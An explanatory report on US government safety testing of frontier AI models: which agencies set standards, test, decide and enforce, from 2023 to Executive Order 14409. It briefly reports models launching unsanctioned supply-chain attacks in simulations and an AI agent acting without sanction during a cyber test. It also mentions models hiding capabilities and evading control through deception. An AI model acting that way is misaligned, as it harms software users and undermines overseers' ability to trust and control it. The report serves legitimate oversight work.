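# Government roles in safety testing of advanced AI models

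## What does it mean for a government to test an AI model, and which bodies could do it?

In government testing of advanced AI, a public body examines what a model can do and how it behaves, usually before the developer offers it to outside users. The practice is new. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the US Commerce Department signed its first agreements with developers in 2024. Companies mostly take part voluntarily, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some safety practices legally required. Governments have yet to settle which public body should write the tests, which should run them, and who may act on a bad result.

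A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT. Its behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers alone what the program will be good at, so it has to be tested. A frontier model is a general-purpose model (one that can write, program, answer questions and much else) at or near the highest level of capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "near" as no more than a year behind the best. A model that deserves close scrutiny one spring may be ordinary by the next, so a government would have to keep updating any list of dangerous models.

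The timing of a test matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can undo such a release, and that users can remove the safety protections by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own data. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can still add a filter or withdraw the product later, but by then the public will have been using it for a while.

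### What a tester looks for

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Most government work so far concerns dangerous capabilities, namely whether a model could help someone break into computers or build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Hacking is the easiest of these to test directly, because a tester can build a practice network, point the model at it and see whether it breaks in. In July 2026 the British institute and its US counterpart jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out while Moonshot was still preparing to publish the model's weights.

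Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon is harder, because testers won't have a novice grow a pathogen. They rely instead on stand-ins, such as questions about laboratory procedure, or on studies of "uplift", which compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Testers often conclude only that they cannot rule out a risk. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

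The cheapest kind of capability test is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer gives and marks. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a draft guide to these benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guide describes them as useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

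Testers also attack safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. A tester tries to get past both, for instance with disguised requests, and records how much effort it took. Testing safeguards is different from measuring capability. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may know nothing about them, or it may know a great deal and reveal it to someone who finds the right wording. For this reason, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains, developers frequently give the US testing centre versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

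The remaining kind of test looks for behaviour that nobody asked for. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will later install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Simulations measure this tendency without harming anyone, but whoever runs such tests still needs a secure place to do so. The institute has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests, and in October it described new security around its evaluations.

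Which risks a tester should cover is debatable. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors cover four kinds: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) lists autonomous behaviour and influence on people among the British institute's subjects, along with weapons and hacking. The US centre concentrates on what it calls "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. The choice of tester depends largely on which risks are to be tested. For example, a signals-intelligence agency is an obvious choice to test for hacking, but an unlikely one to test for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

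### How much of the model the tester sees

Two equally skilled testers can reach different conclusions about the same model if the developer gives one of them more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into levels. At the lowest level, the tester can use only the product available to any customer. The model has already been released, the developer's guardrails hide its full capabilities, and usage limits can stop the tester from running enough trials for a statistically sound result.

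With black-box access before release, the tester sends the model requests and reads its replies but cannot see its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues include several valuable extras at this level, such as a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Another is the raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces on the way to an answer, which helps a tester distinguish a model that could not do a task from one that declined to or held back. The weakness of black-box access is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible requests, so the result depends heavily on how well they choose them.

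Grey-box access gives the tester a partial view of the model's internals. The tester may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, and so can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without having to sample one. The tester may also fine-tune the model on chosen data. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper bound on the model's abilities, since it approximates what a determined thief or a user of downloadable weights could get the model to do. The risk for the developer is that the same probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and design.

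White-box access lets the tester see and alter the model's full internal state while it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered capabilities that questioning from outside had missed altogether. A developer can provide this access without handing over a copy of the weights, by having the tester work on its premises or through an interface that leaves the weights on its servers. This matters to companies because anyone who holds the weights can run and change the model without the developer's involvement.

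Access also includes information and time. Testers can target their tests better if they know what went into the training data and what the company's own tests found. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside testers had one week each with two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, testers can usually run the tools they already have but cannot design new ones or repeat what failed. During a longer testing period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one the public gets.

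Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the stakes, with black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when a release decision depends on the result. By that reasoning, a government that wants the power to hold back a model needs much more access to it than one that only wants to be informed.

### Four jobs that need not sit in one office

Government work on AI safety involves four separate jobs: setting the standard, running the test, deciding what follows from the result, and enforcing that decision. Arguments about who should do this work often treat the four as one. In older industries, one agency may do several of these jobs. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, makes a comparison with cars, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes into walls before publishing the data; the agency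 also sets national safety standards.

Suppose instead that a developer has a new model that can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. NIST might have published the method for measuring that skill. The National Security Agency might run the test on a classified network, against targets that civilian laboratories aren't allowed to see. The White House might decide whether to delay the release for a month while software makers patch the flaws. If the developer refused to wait, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau might be the only office with a legal means of stopping the release. A weakness in any one of these four bodies could undo the work of the others.

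The example also shows why skill at testing does not by itself entitle a body to decide. A test can establish that the attacks work, but not how much hospitals and banks would gain from using the same model to find their own flaws first, or whether a delay achieves anything when a rival's model is nearly as good. Britain's AI Security Institute defined its job modestly in an early statement of its mission, saying that evaluations were meant to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. It was up to ministers to decide what to do with that understanding.

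A "standard" can mean an agreed way of measuring, so that two laboratories testing the same model get comparable numbers, or it can mean the result at which a model counts as too dangerous to release freely. NIST's benchmark guide is the first kind, which takes technical skill and patience to write. Setting a threshold for danger requires a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and people who are happy to leave measurement to NIST may want someone else, or an elected body, to make that judgement.

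### The American candidates

No single US agency is the obvious choice for all four jobs. The following bodies already do some of this work or could plausibly take it on.

| Body | What it does, and why it is a candidate |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Develops measurement methods and voluntary standards with industry. It has long experience of technical guidance and does not police companies. |
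| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside NIST | Tests models under voluntary agreements and leads the government's unclassified evaluations. It had completed more than 40 by May 2026, on a budget of about $10 million a year. |
| National Security Agency (NSA), Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence and protects national security computer systems. It knows attack methods that civilian testers may not see, and it has an AI Security Center. |
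| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and helps states and operators of hospitals, utilities and the like. |
| Treasury Department | Oversees much of the financial system, an obvious target for AI-assisted attacks, and leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws. |
| Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories | Designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Its scientists can judge whether a model's answers about them are right, which few people outside have the clearance to do. |
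| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce Department | Administers export controls on sensitive technology. It can forbid a transfer, which NIST cannot. |
| Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, White House | Coordinate agencies and advise the president on cyber policy and science. They sit close to decisions and run no test laboratories. |
| State agencies and attorneys general | Agencies can collect reports and registrations from developers under state law. Attorneys general can sue companies that break it. |

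These bodies already work together to some extent. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government who give feedback on its evaluations and may take part in them. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. By November 2026 its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, used a third name, in which "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. CAISI is still the more familiar name.

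### What gives a decision its force

The legal instrument behind each of these bodies determines whether it can make a developer do something. The lightest is a voluntary agreement, in which the developer and the agency write down what each will provide. The developer can decline to sign. CAISI has agreements of this type with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They are quick to make and easy to adjust. For example, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson describing the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships, which date from 2024, as ongoing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). Outsiders may be unable to check the terms. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following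 month that the White House had not released it.

An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can redirect their staff and attention within days, but it cannot create new crimes or provide new funding. A private company can legally ignore an order unless an existing statute gives an agency power over that company. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 on frontier models, closes with the usual limits: agencies must act within existing law and available appropriations, and nobody gains a right to enforce the order in court. The next president can also cancel an order. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. CAISI's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic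 outlasted it, which suggests that an arrangement can be more durable than its legal form implies when both sides find it useful.

A statute is the strongest legal basis for testing and the slowest to obtain. Congress must pass it, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. A statute can require every developer above a certain size to submit to tests, and it can set penalties and authorise funding for the tester. Only another statute or a court ruling can undo it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) listed a bill that would make pre-release evaluation mandatory for certain models, and left Congress to consider whether the voluntary approach was enough. States can pass their own statutes, but Congress has the power to displace them with federal law (preemption).

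Congress authorized export controls by statute, so a company that defies them faces real penalties, but officials decide what to restrict and can impose or lift a restriction without a new vote in Congress. The controls are meant to keep sensitive goods, software and know-how from foreign buyers and governments, not to regulate the safety of products at home. They can still affect domestic users, because a company that cannot readily separate foreign users from American ones may have to cut off both. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber skills. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how that step affects industry compliance. A developer that has watched it happen may be more reluctant to refuse a voluntary test.

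## How did the federal testing role change between 2023 and May 2026?

In early 2023, no US agency had a regular role in testing frontier models. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had agreements with five companies to test their models before release, and other officials were trying to take over some of that work. Two presidents made these changes without a new law, and neither gave any agency the power to stop a release because of a test result. The table shows who was assigned each of the four jobs after each change, according to official documents.

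| Change | Writes the standard | Runs the test | Decides what follows | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: voluntary commitments | Companies | Companies and outside experts of their choice | Companies | Nobody |
| October 2023: Executive Order 14110 | NIST, as guidelines | Companies; the Energy Department builds tools of its own | Companies | Commerce can compel reports |
| October 2024: National Security Memorandum | AI Safety Institute, as guidance | AI Safety Institute (unclassified), NSA (classified cyber), Energy Department (nuclear) | Companies, with advice from the institute | No change |
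| January 2025: revocation of the 2023 order | No change | No change | Companies | Commerce loses its mandate to compel reports |
| June 2025: the institute becomes CAISI | CAISI and other parts of NIST, as voluntary standards | CAISI leads unclassified tests | Companies | Nobody |
| May 2026: new agreements | No change | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies, with classified tests possible | Companies | Nobody |

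### Company promises and a duty to report

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. The first of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns red-teaming, in which people inside and outside a company attack a model to find its flaws. The companies would test whether a model could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, control physical equipment, or copy itself. They would also test for social harms such as bias. They promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations, leaving out anything too dangerous to disclose. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then on the market.

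The government had no part in these tests. Each company chose its own outside experts and judged its own results, and the document set no penalty for breaking a commitment. It mentioned NIST only as the author of a risk management framework that companies might adopt as a shared standard. The administration called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Fifteen companies signed in 2023, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined them.

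On October 30, 2023, Biden made part of this compulsory. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the commerce secretary to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that performed very well at dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

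Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests. NIST was to write guidelines for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. Companies that had run none had no results to report. The requirement also did not stop a company from releasing a model after alarming test results.

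Nobody can be sure before training that a model will meet such a definition, so the order also set a temporary threshold based on computing. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so the same training run might take a month.

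A computing threshold lets a company report early, because it knows roughly how much computing it will use before it starts training. But computing is a poor measure of danger, because training methods improve and a later model may reach the same hacking skill with a fraction of the computing. The order allowed for this by requiring Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence.

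The legal authority for the reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. In the Federal Register (2024), Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said the Act lets the president obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, including for studies of the industrial base. The bureau reasoned that makers of military equipment would come to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know who was developing them, how reliable they were and how well their developers guarded them. This is a good argument for collecting information, but withholding a commercial product from the public would require a much stronger one.

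The bureau sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September it proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports, which would cover the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the threshold would have to keep filing until it had confirmed in seven quarterly reports that nothing had changed. The government would have received regular information about frontier development, including models not yet trained.

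### New work for NIST and the Energy Department

Executive Order 14110 also gave agencies 270 days to finish several technical tasks. NIST had to write the red-teaming guidelines, start an initiative on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and help make testing environments available. The guidelines did not cover AI in national security systems. The Energy Department had to plan its own evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for running controlled tests). At a minimum, the tools had to cover nuclear, biological, chemical, energy security and critical infrastructure threats. They also had to be able to assess models somewhat more capable than those available at the time.

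Agencies reported in July 2024 that they had finished all the 270-day tasks on schedule, according to the White House. Some of the results were still drafts, including guidelines on managing the misuse of dual-use models, which had gone out for public comment.

In the week that Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST to support these tasks, particularly the evaluation of the most advanced models. Commerce set up the institute, although news accounts, including one by Axios, credit the order itself. Cancelling the order therefore did not automatically close the institute.

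The institute took some time to begin testing models. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce reported that it had staffed the institute and created a consortium of about 280 members to work on AI safety. The institute reached its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. From then on, a federal agency could examine a frontier model before release without having to rely on the developer's report.

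### The 2024 division of labour

By October 2024, several agencies had some claim to test the same models. Biden divided the work among them on October 24 in the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact for developers and told it to lead voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The institute would test for risks involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting on their own. Where appropriate, it would also test for effects on privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression.

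The NSA's AI Security Center was to build rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber skills. The Energy Department was to lead testing for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through the agency that maintains the nuclear stockpile. The department had to be able to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and to test versions it had fine-tuned to bring out more of the model's ability.

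Chemical and biological testing was less settled. The institute was responsible for unclassified testing, but classified testing required a roadmap from the institute, the Energy Department and the Homeland Security Department, as well as a pilot project at Energy. Homeland Security would provide information on threats and help interpret the results. CISA remained separately responsible for applying the institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

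Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would send the developer that finding and any recommended remedy, but could not order the developer to accept the remedy. The institute's first assignment, to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, also depended on the companies' cooperation. The institute would report to the president at least once a year.

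Agencies that wanted to buy a model could still run their own tests outside this arrangement, and the institute was not responsible for judging whether a model suited national security use. A model could therefore undergo two federal tests, one to assess what a malicious user could do with it and another to assess whether soldiers or analysts could rely on it.

In late November 2024, the institute created the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to put the memorandum into practice. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* describes its task as researching and testing models in areas critical to national security and public safety. The earliest deadline for a new testing capability, 120 days after the memorandum, fell on February 21, 2025, a month after Biden left office, so the new administration would have to decide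 whether to carry out the plan.

### What the Trump administration cancelled and what it renamed

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. Commerce was no longer instructed to collect mandatory reports, which was a real loss, but the institute remained open and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) therefore overstates the change to testing when it says that his administration spent its first year dismantling every meaningful AI safety effort of the Biden years. The tone changed more sharply. Weeks after the inauguration, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

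In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The institute could never limit innovators, because its guidance was voluntary and its tests depended on consent, so the remark is better read as a signal about future policy than as a description of what had changed.

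Lutnick's mission list and the 2024 memorandum both made the Commerce body industry's primary contact in the government and had it lead unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. Both also covered cyber, biological and chemical risks. Lutnick's list dropped privacy, discrimination and free expression. It also dropped systems acting on their own, though its wording ("such as") left room for unlisted subjects.

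He also gave CAISI new tasks. It would examine models from rival countries for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and compare American and foreign capabilities. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing what the department considered burdensome regulation of American technology. Lobbying against other countries' rules may make it harder for CAISI to persuade those countries to trust its measurements.

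In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of recommended policies that confirmed CAISI's lead role in testing. CAISI would evaluate frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with developers, with help from agencies that had expertise in weapons and hacking. The plan did not require companies to submit models. It also called on CAISI and the security agencies to build and update a shared set of evaluations, on federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, and on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk management framework.

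The administration's National Policy Framework of March 2026 continued this approach. The framework was a set of recommendations to Congress that followed a December 2025 order on state AI laws. It advised against creating a new federal rule-making body for AI and favoured existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asked Congress to ensure that national security agencies had the technical capacity to understand frontier models and to plan for their risks in consultation with developers. As late as that spring, the administration wanted the government to be well informed about these models but was not seeking a say in their release.

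### Why Mythos changed the administration's position

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected organisations, including Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, so that they could secure their systems. Mozilla reported finding some 270 bugs with Mythos Preview and other models (Uren, 2026, *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*). It gave much of the credit to the software it had built around the models, and said that older models had also found an impressive number of flaws. Still, the episode gave officials a long list of real defects in a product that millions of people use, which earlier debates about AI risk had lacked.

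The administration also had little control over who got access to Mythos. A private company had decided on its own that the model was too dangerous for general release, and had chosen who would get it first. Another company might decide differently, so one developer's caution would not protect banks or government networks for long. By early May, Axios reported, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos's capabilities and Chinese laboratories were racing to catch up.

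Relations with Anthropic complicated matters. About two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk", in effect blacklisting it. The White House was now drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Anthropic's new models. The government wanted both to use these systems for its own defence and to learn what attackers could do with them.

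Mythos was probably only part of the explanation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an architect of the administration's light-touch policy, was stepping back from daily work at the same time, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was preparing to leave. Influence passed to a broader group of officials. But new personnel alone would not explain why the policy changed within weeks of the March framework, or why the proposals that followed dealt largely with the hacking skills Mythos had demonstrated.

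Those proposals would have given the government very different amounts of power. According to Axios, one option was a formal government review of new models before release. Some officials preferred letting the government see models first without the power to block them. Separately, the White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. The first option would have let the government decide whether a model could be released, a power no agency had ever held. Under the others, the government would have tested models or controlled its own purchases, and companies would still have chosen when to sell to everyone else.

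Officials also disagreed about who should be in charge. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed an evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence, although CAISI was ahead in expertise and equipment. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent, the Treasury secretary, thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. On May 21 the White House again delayed its planned executive order. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the following month.

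### The May 2026 agreements and the missing web page

During this argument, Commerce expanded its existing arrangement. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They covered joint research and evaluations before and after release, and NIST said they supported "voluntary product improvements". The department had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan.

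The agreements also supported testing in classified environments. Both the 2024 memorandum and Lutnick's mission list had described the Commerce body's own evaluations as unclassified. The new terms may mean that CAISI's staff would do some classified testing themselves, or that specialists from other agencies would do it under agreements CAISI had negotiated. Either way, a company could deal with one office and still have its model tested against classified material, which weakened the argument that classified testing needed a new centre elsewhere.

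Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that by May 11 the link to the announcement on Commerce's website led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Uren cites a *Washington Post* report that blamed "sensitivity" at the White House. The report's sources called the conflict between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight". That explanation relies on unnamed officials, though it fits the timing. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was still asking for a justification and gave Commerce until September 1 to answer (Khanna, 2026).

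Taking down an announcement does not cancel a contract, and these accounts give no indication that the companies or CAISI withdrew. In practice, outsiders lost the official description of what the companies had agreed to.

### Why the agreements lasted and the reporting duty did not

The company agreements survived a change of president, a change of mission and a public quarrel over who should run the testing. They let CAISI examine models that it has no legal right to see, and they give the companies testing by experts in weapons and hacking. Axios reported in May that the AI laboratories also saw a need to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps". If that is right, the companies cooperate partly to avoid a compulsory system, and they could cooperate less if that threat went away.

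Methods of testing also carried over. Cyber, biological and chemical risks appear in the 2023 commitments, the 2024 memorandum and the 2025 mission list. The Energy Department's instruction to test modified models is similar to CAISI's later use of versions with reduced safeguards. The TRAINS group was still advising on evaluations in May 2026. Such technical work is easy for a new administration to keep, because a test of hacking skill is as useful to officials worried about China as to those worried about safety in general. Tests for discrimination lacked such broad support and disappeared from the mission.

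It is less clear how many of the staff stayed. The organisation remained inside NIST throughout, but Axios reported that it changed significantly early in Trump's term, and its leadership was unstable again in the spring of 2026. It kept producing evaluations, including one of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so at least a working team must have remained.

The reporting duty had no such protection. It imposed work on companies and offered them little in return, so they had no reason to continue once the order was gone. It also conflicted with the new administration's view that government demands were slowing American developers. The agreements only partly replace it, because they cover only the models that participating companies choose to hand over, and companies can choose not to sign. The reports would have covered every developer above the threshold and begun before training did. A government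 that relies on agreements may learn a great deal about a cooperative company's finished model without learning anything about a training run at a company that has not signed.

A later president could try to restore the duty without a new AI law, because Trump cancelled Biden's instruction but did not change the Defense Production Act. This would depend on Congress continuing to renew the Act, and the next president could cancel the duty again.

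## What does Executive Order 14409 assign, and to whom?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, settling part of the argument over who should test frontier models. The order gave Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking skills and a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government new models early. It gave NIST an advisory role. It does not mention CAISI, NIST's testing centre, even though CAISI already had testing agreements with five developers.

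### Who designs the test and who decides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, sets two tasks. The first is to create a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second is to create the voluntary framework. The same three departments must do both, after consulting White House officials and NIST. The NSA director decides on the threshold, after consulting a different list of people.

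| Office | Role in designing the benchmark and framework | Role in setting the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Designer | None named |
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Designer | Director decides |
| CISA, for Homeland Security | Designer | Adviser |
| National cyber director, for the White House chief of staff | Adviser | Adviser |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Adviser | Adviser |
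| NIST, for the Commerce Department | Adviser | None named |
| Other Defense Department officials | None named | Advisers, as appropriate |

A duty to consult is fairly weak. The designers must ask NIST how to build a reliable benchmark, but they can ignore its advice without recording the disagreement. NIST's absence from the last column is odder, because it had published draft guidance on automated benchmarks only months before. The Congressional Research Service's list of the order's tasks puts the NSA first among the bodies responsible for the benchmark and Treasury first for the framework. The order gives both tasks to all three agencies, though they may have divided the work that way in practice.

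It is less clear who decides whether a particular model is over the threshold. The order directs the designers to "determine the threshold" and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and the order does not specify who compares each model with it. Commentators generally assume that the director does both. For example, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, says that the NSA director designates covered models. That arrangement is likelier, since the NSA knows the threshold and has the expertise to run the classified tests.

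The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the order, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to examine it.

### What developers can choose to do

The framework gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early, partly so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

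The order also directs CISA to help certain defenders obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These defenders include federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order does not specify whether they would count as trusted partners or have to wait for general release.

In the order, the 30 days come before the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The public would normally get the model later, on a date that the order does not regulate. Press accounts often get this wrong. For example, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a model's public release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit to obtain the framework, gets the end of the period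 nearly right but describes the government's access as "exclusive". The order does not use that word, and it does not forbid a developer from letting a private evaluator test the model during those 30 days.

The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. A commentary in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order invokes none. Even so, when journalists reported in July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" to release GPT-5.6, a White House official cited the order and replied, "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

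The clause is narrower than that reply suggests, because it limits only how officials may read section 3. Section 5 preserves any powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model will have noticed this. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if safety concerns emerge afterwards.

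### One model's path to release

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to trusted partners on March 31, 2027, and to everyone else on May 12. The dates in this table are invented. The only interval from the order is the maximum of 30 days before March 31.

| Date (2027) | Step | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered | No date or stage of training for asking, and no office named to take the question |
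| January 25 | The government answers | No deadline and no appeal; the criterion is classified |
| February 15 | Both sides agree on security terms | No date; subjects listed, but no actual terms |
| March 1 | Government access begins | No minimum period, so a single day would be enough |
| March 1–30 | Government experts test the model | No tester named for individual models; results go to developers only "as appropriate" |
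| March 22 | The developer and the government choose trusted partners | No date, no number of partners and no detailed criteria |
| March 31 | Partners receive the model | No pass mark, and no procedure if the tests go badly |
| May 12 | General release | No date, no minimum wait after the partners' release and no criterion |

In this example the government gets the model 72 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, as in the press accounts, government access would start on April 12, twelve days after the banks and utilities had begun using the model. Under the order's wording, the government can look for flaws in its own networks before anyone else has the model. The 30-day period depends on there being a partner stage, however, and would have no obvious endpoint if a developer planned to release a model to everyone at once.

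The lack of a pass mark matters more than the lack of dates. Section 3 doesn't specify what should happen if the NSA finds on March 20 that the model can break into hospital networks. The developer could postpone the release, add safeguards or go ahead. Officials could try to persuade the developer or turn to a different law.

The draft that circulated in May would have given the government more time. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarising a report by Axios, describes a voluntary framework that would have asked laboratories to give the government their models at least 90 days before public release, and to let some operators of critical infrastructure use them too. The draft's 90 days and the order's 30 days end at different points, so the start dates are less than 60 days apart. For the imaginary model, government access would have started on February 11 under the draft,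 only 18 days before the March 1 date under the order. More importantly, the draft set a minimum period, while the signed order sets a maximum. A developer that offered the government one week would have fallen short of what the draft asked, but would do everything the order's framework provides for.

### Who handles the flaws that testers find

A model good at hacking will find software flaws faster than the software's owners can fix them. Section 2 of the order therefore told the Treasury secretary to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that teams do not interfere with each other, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which to fix first, and helps distribute the patches.

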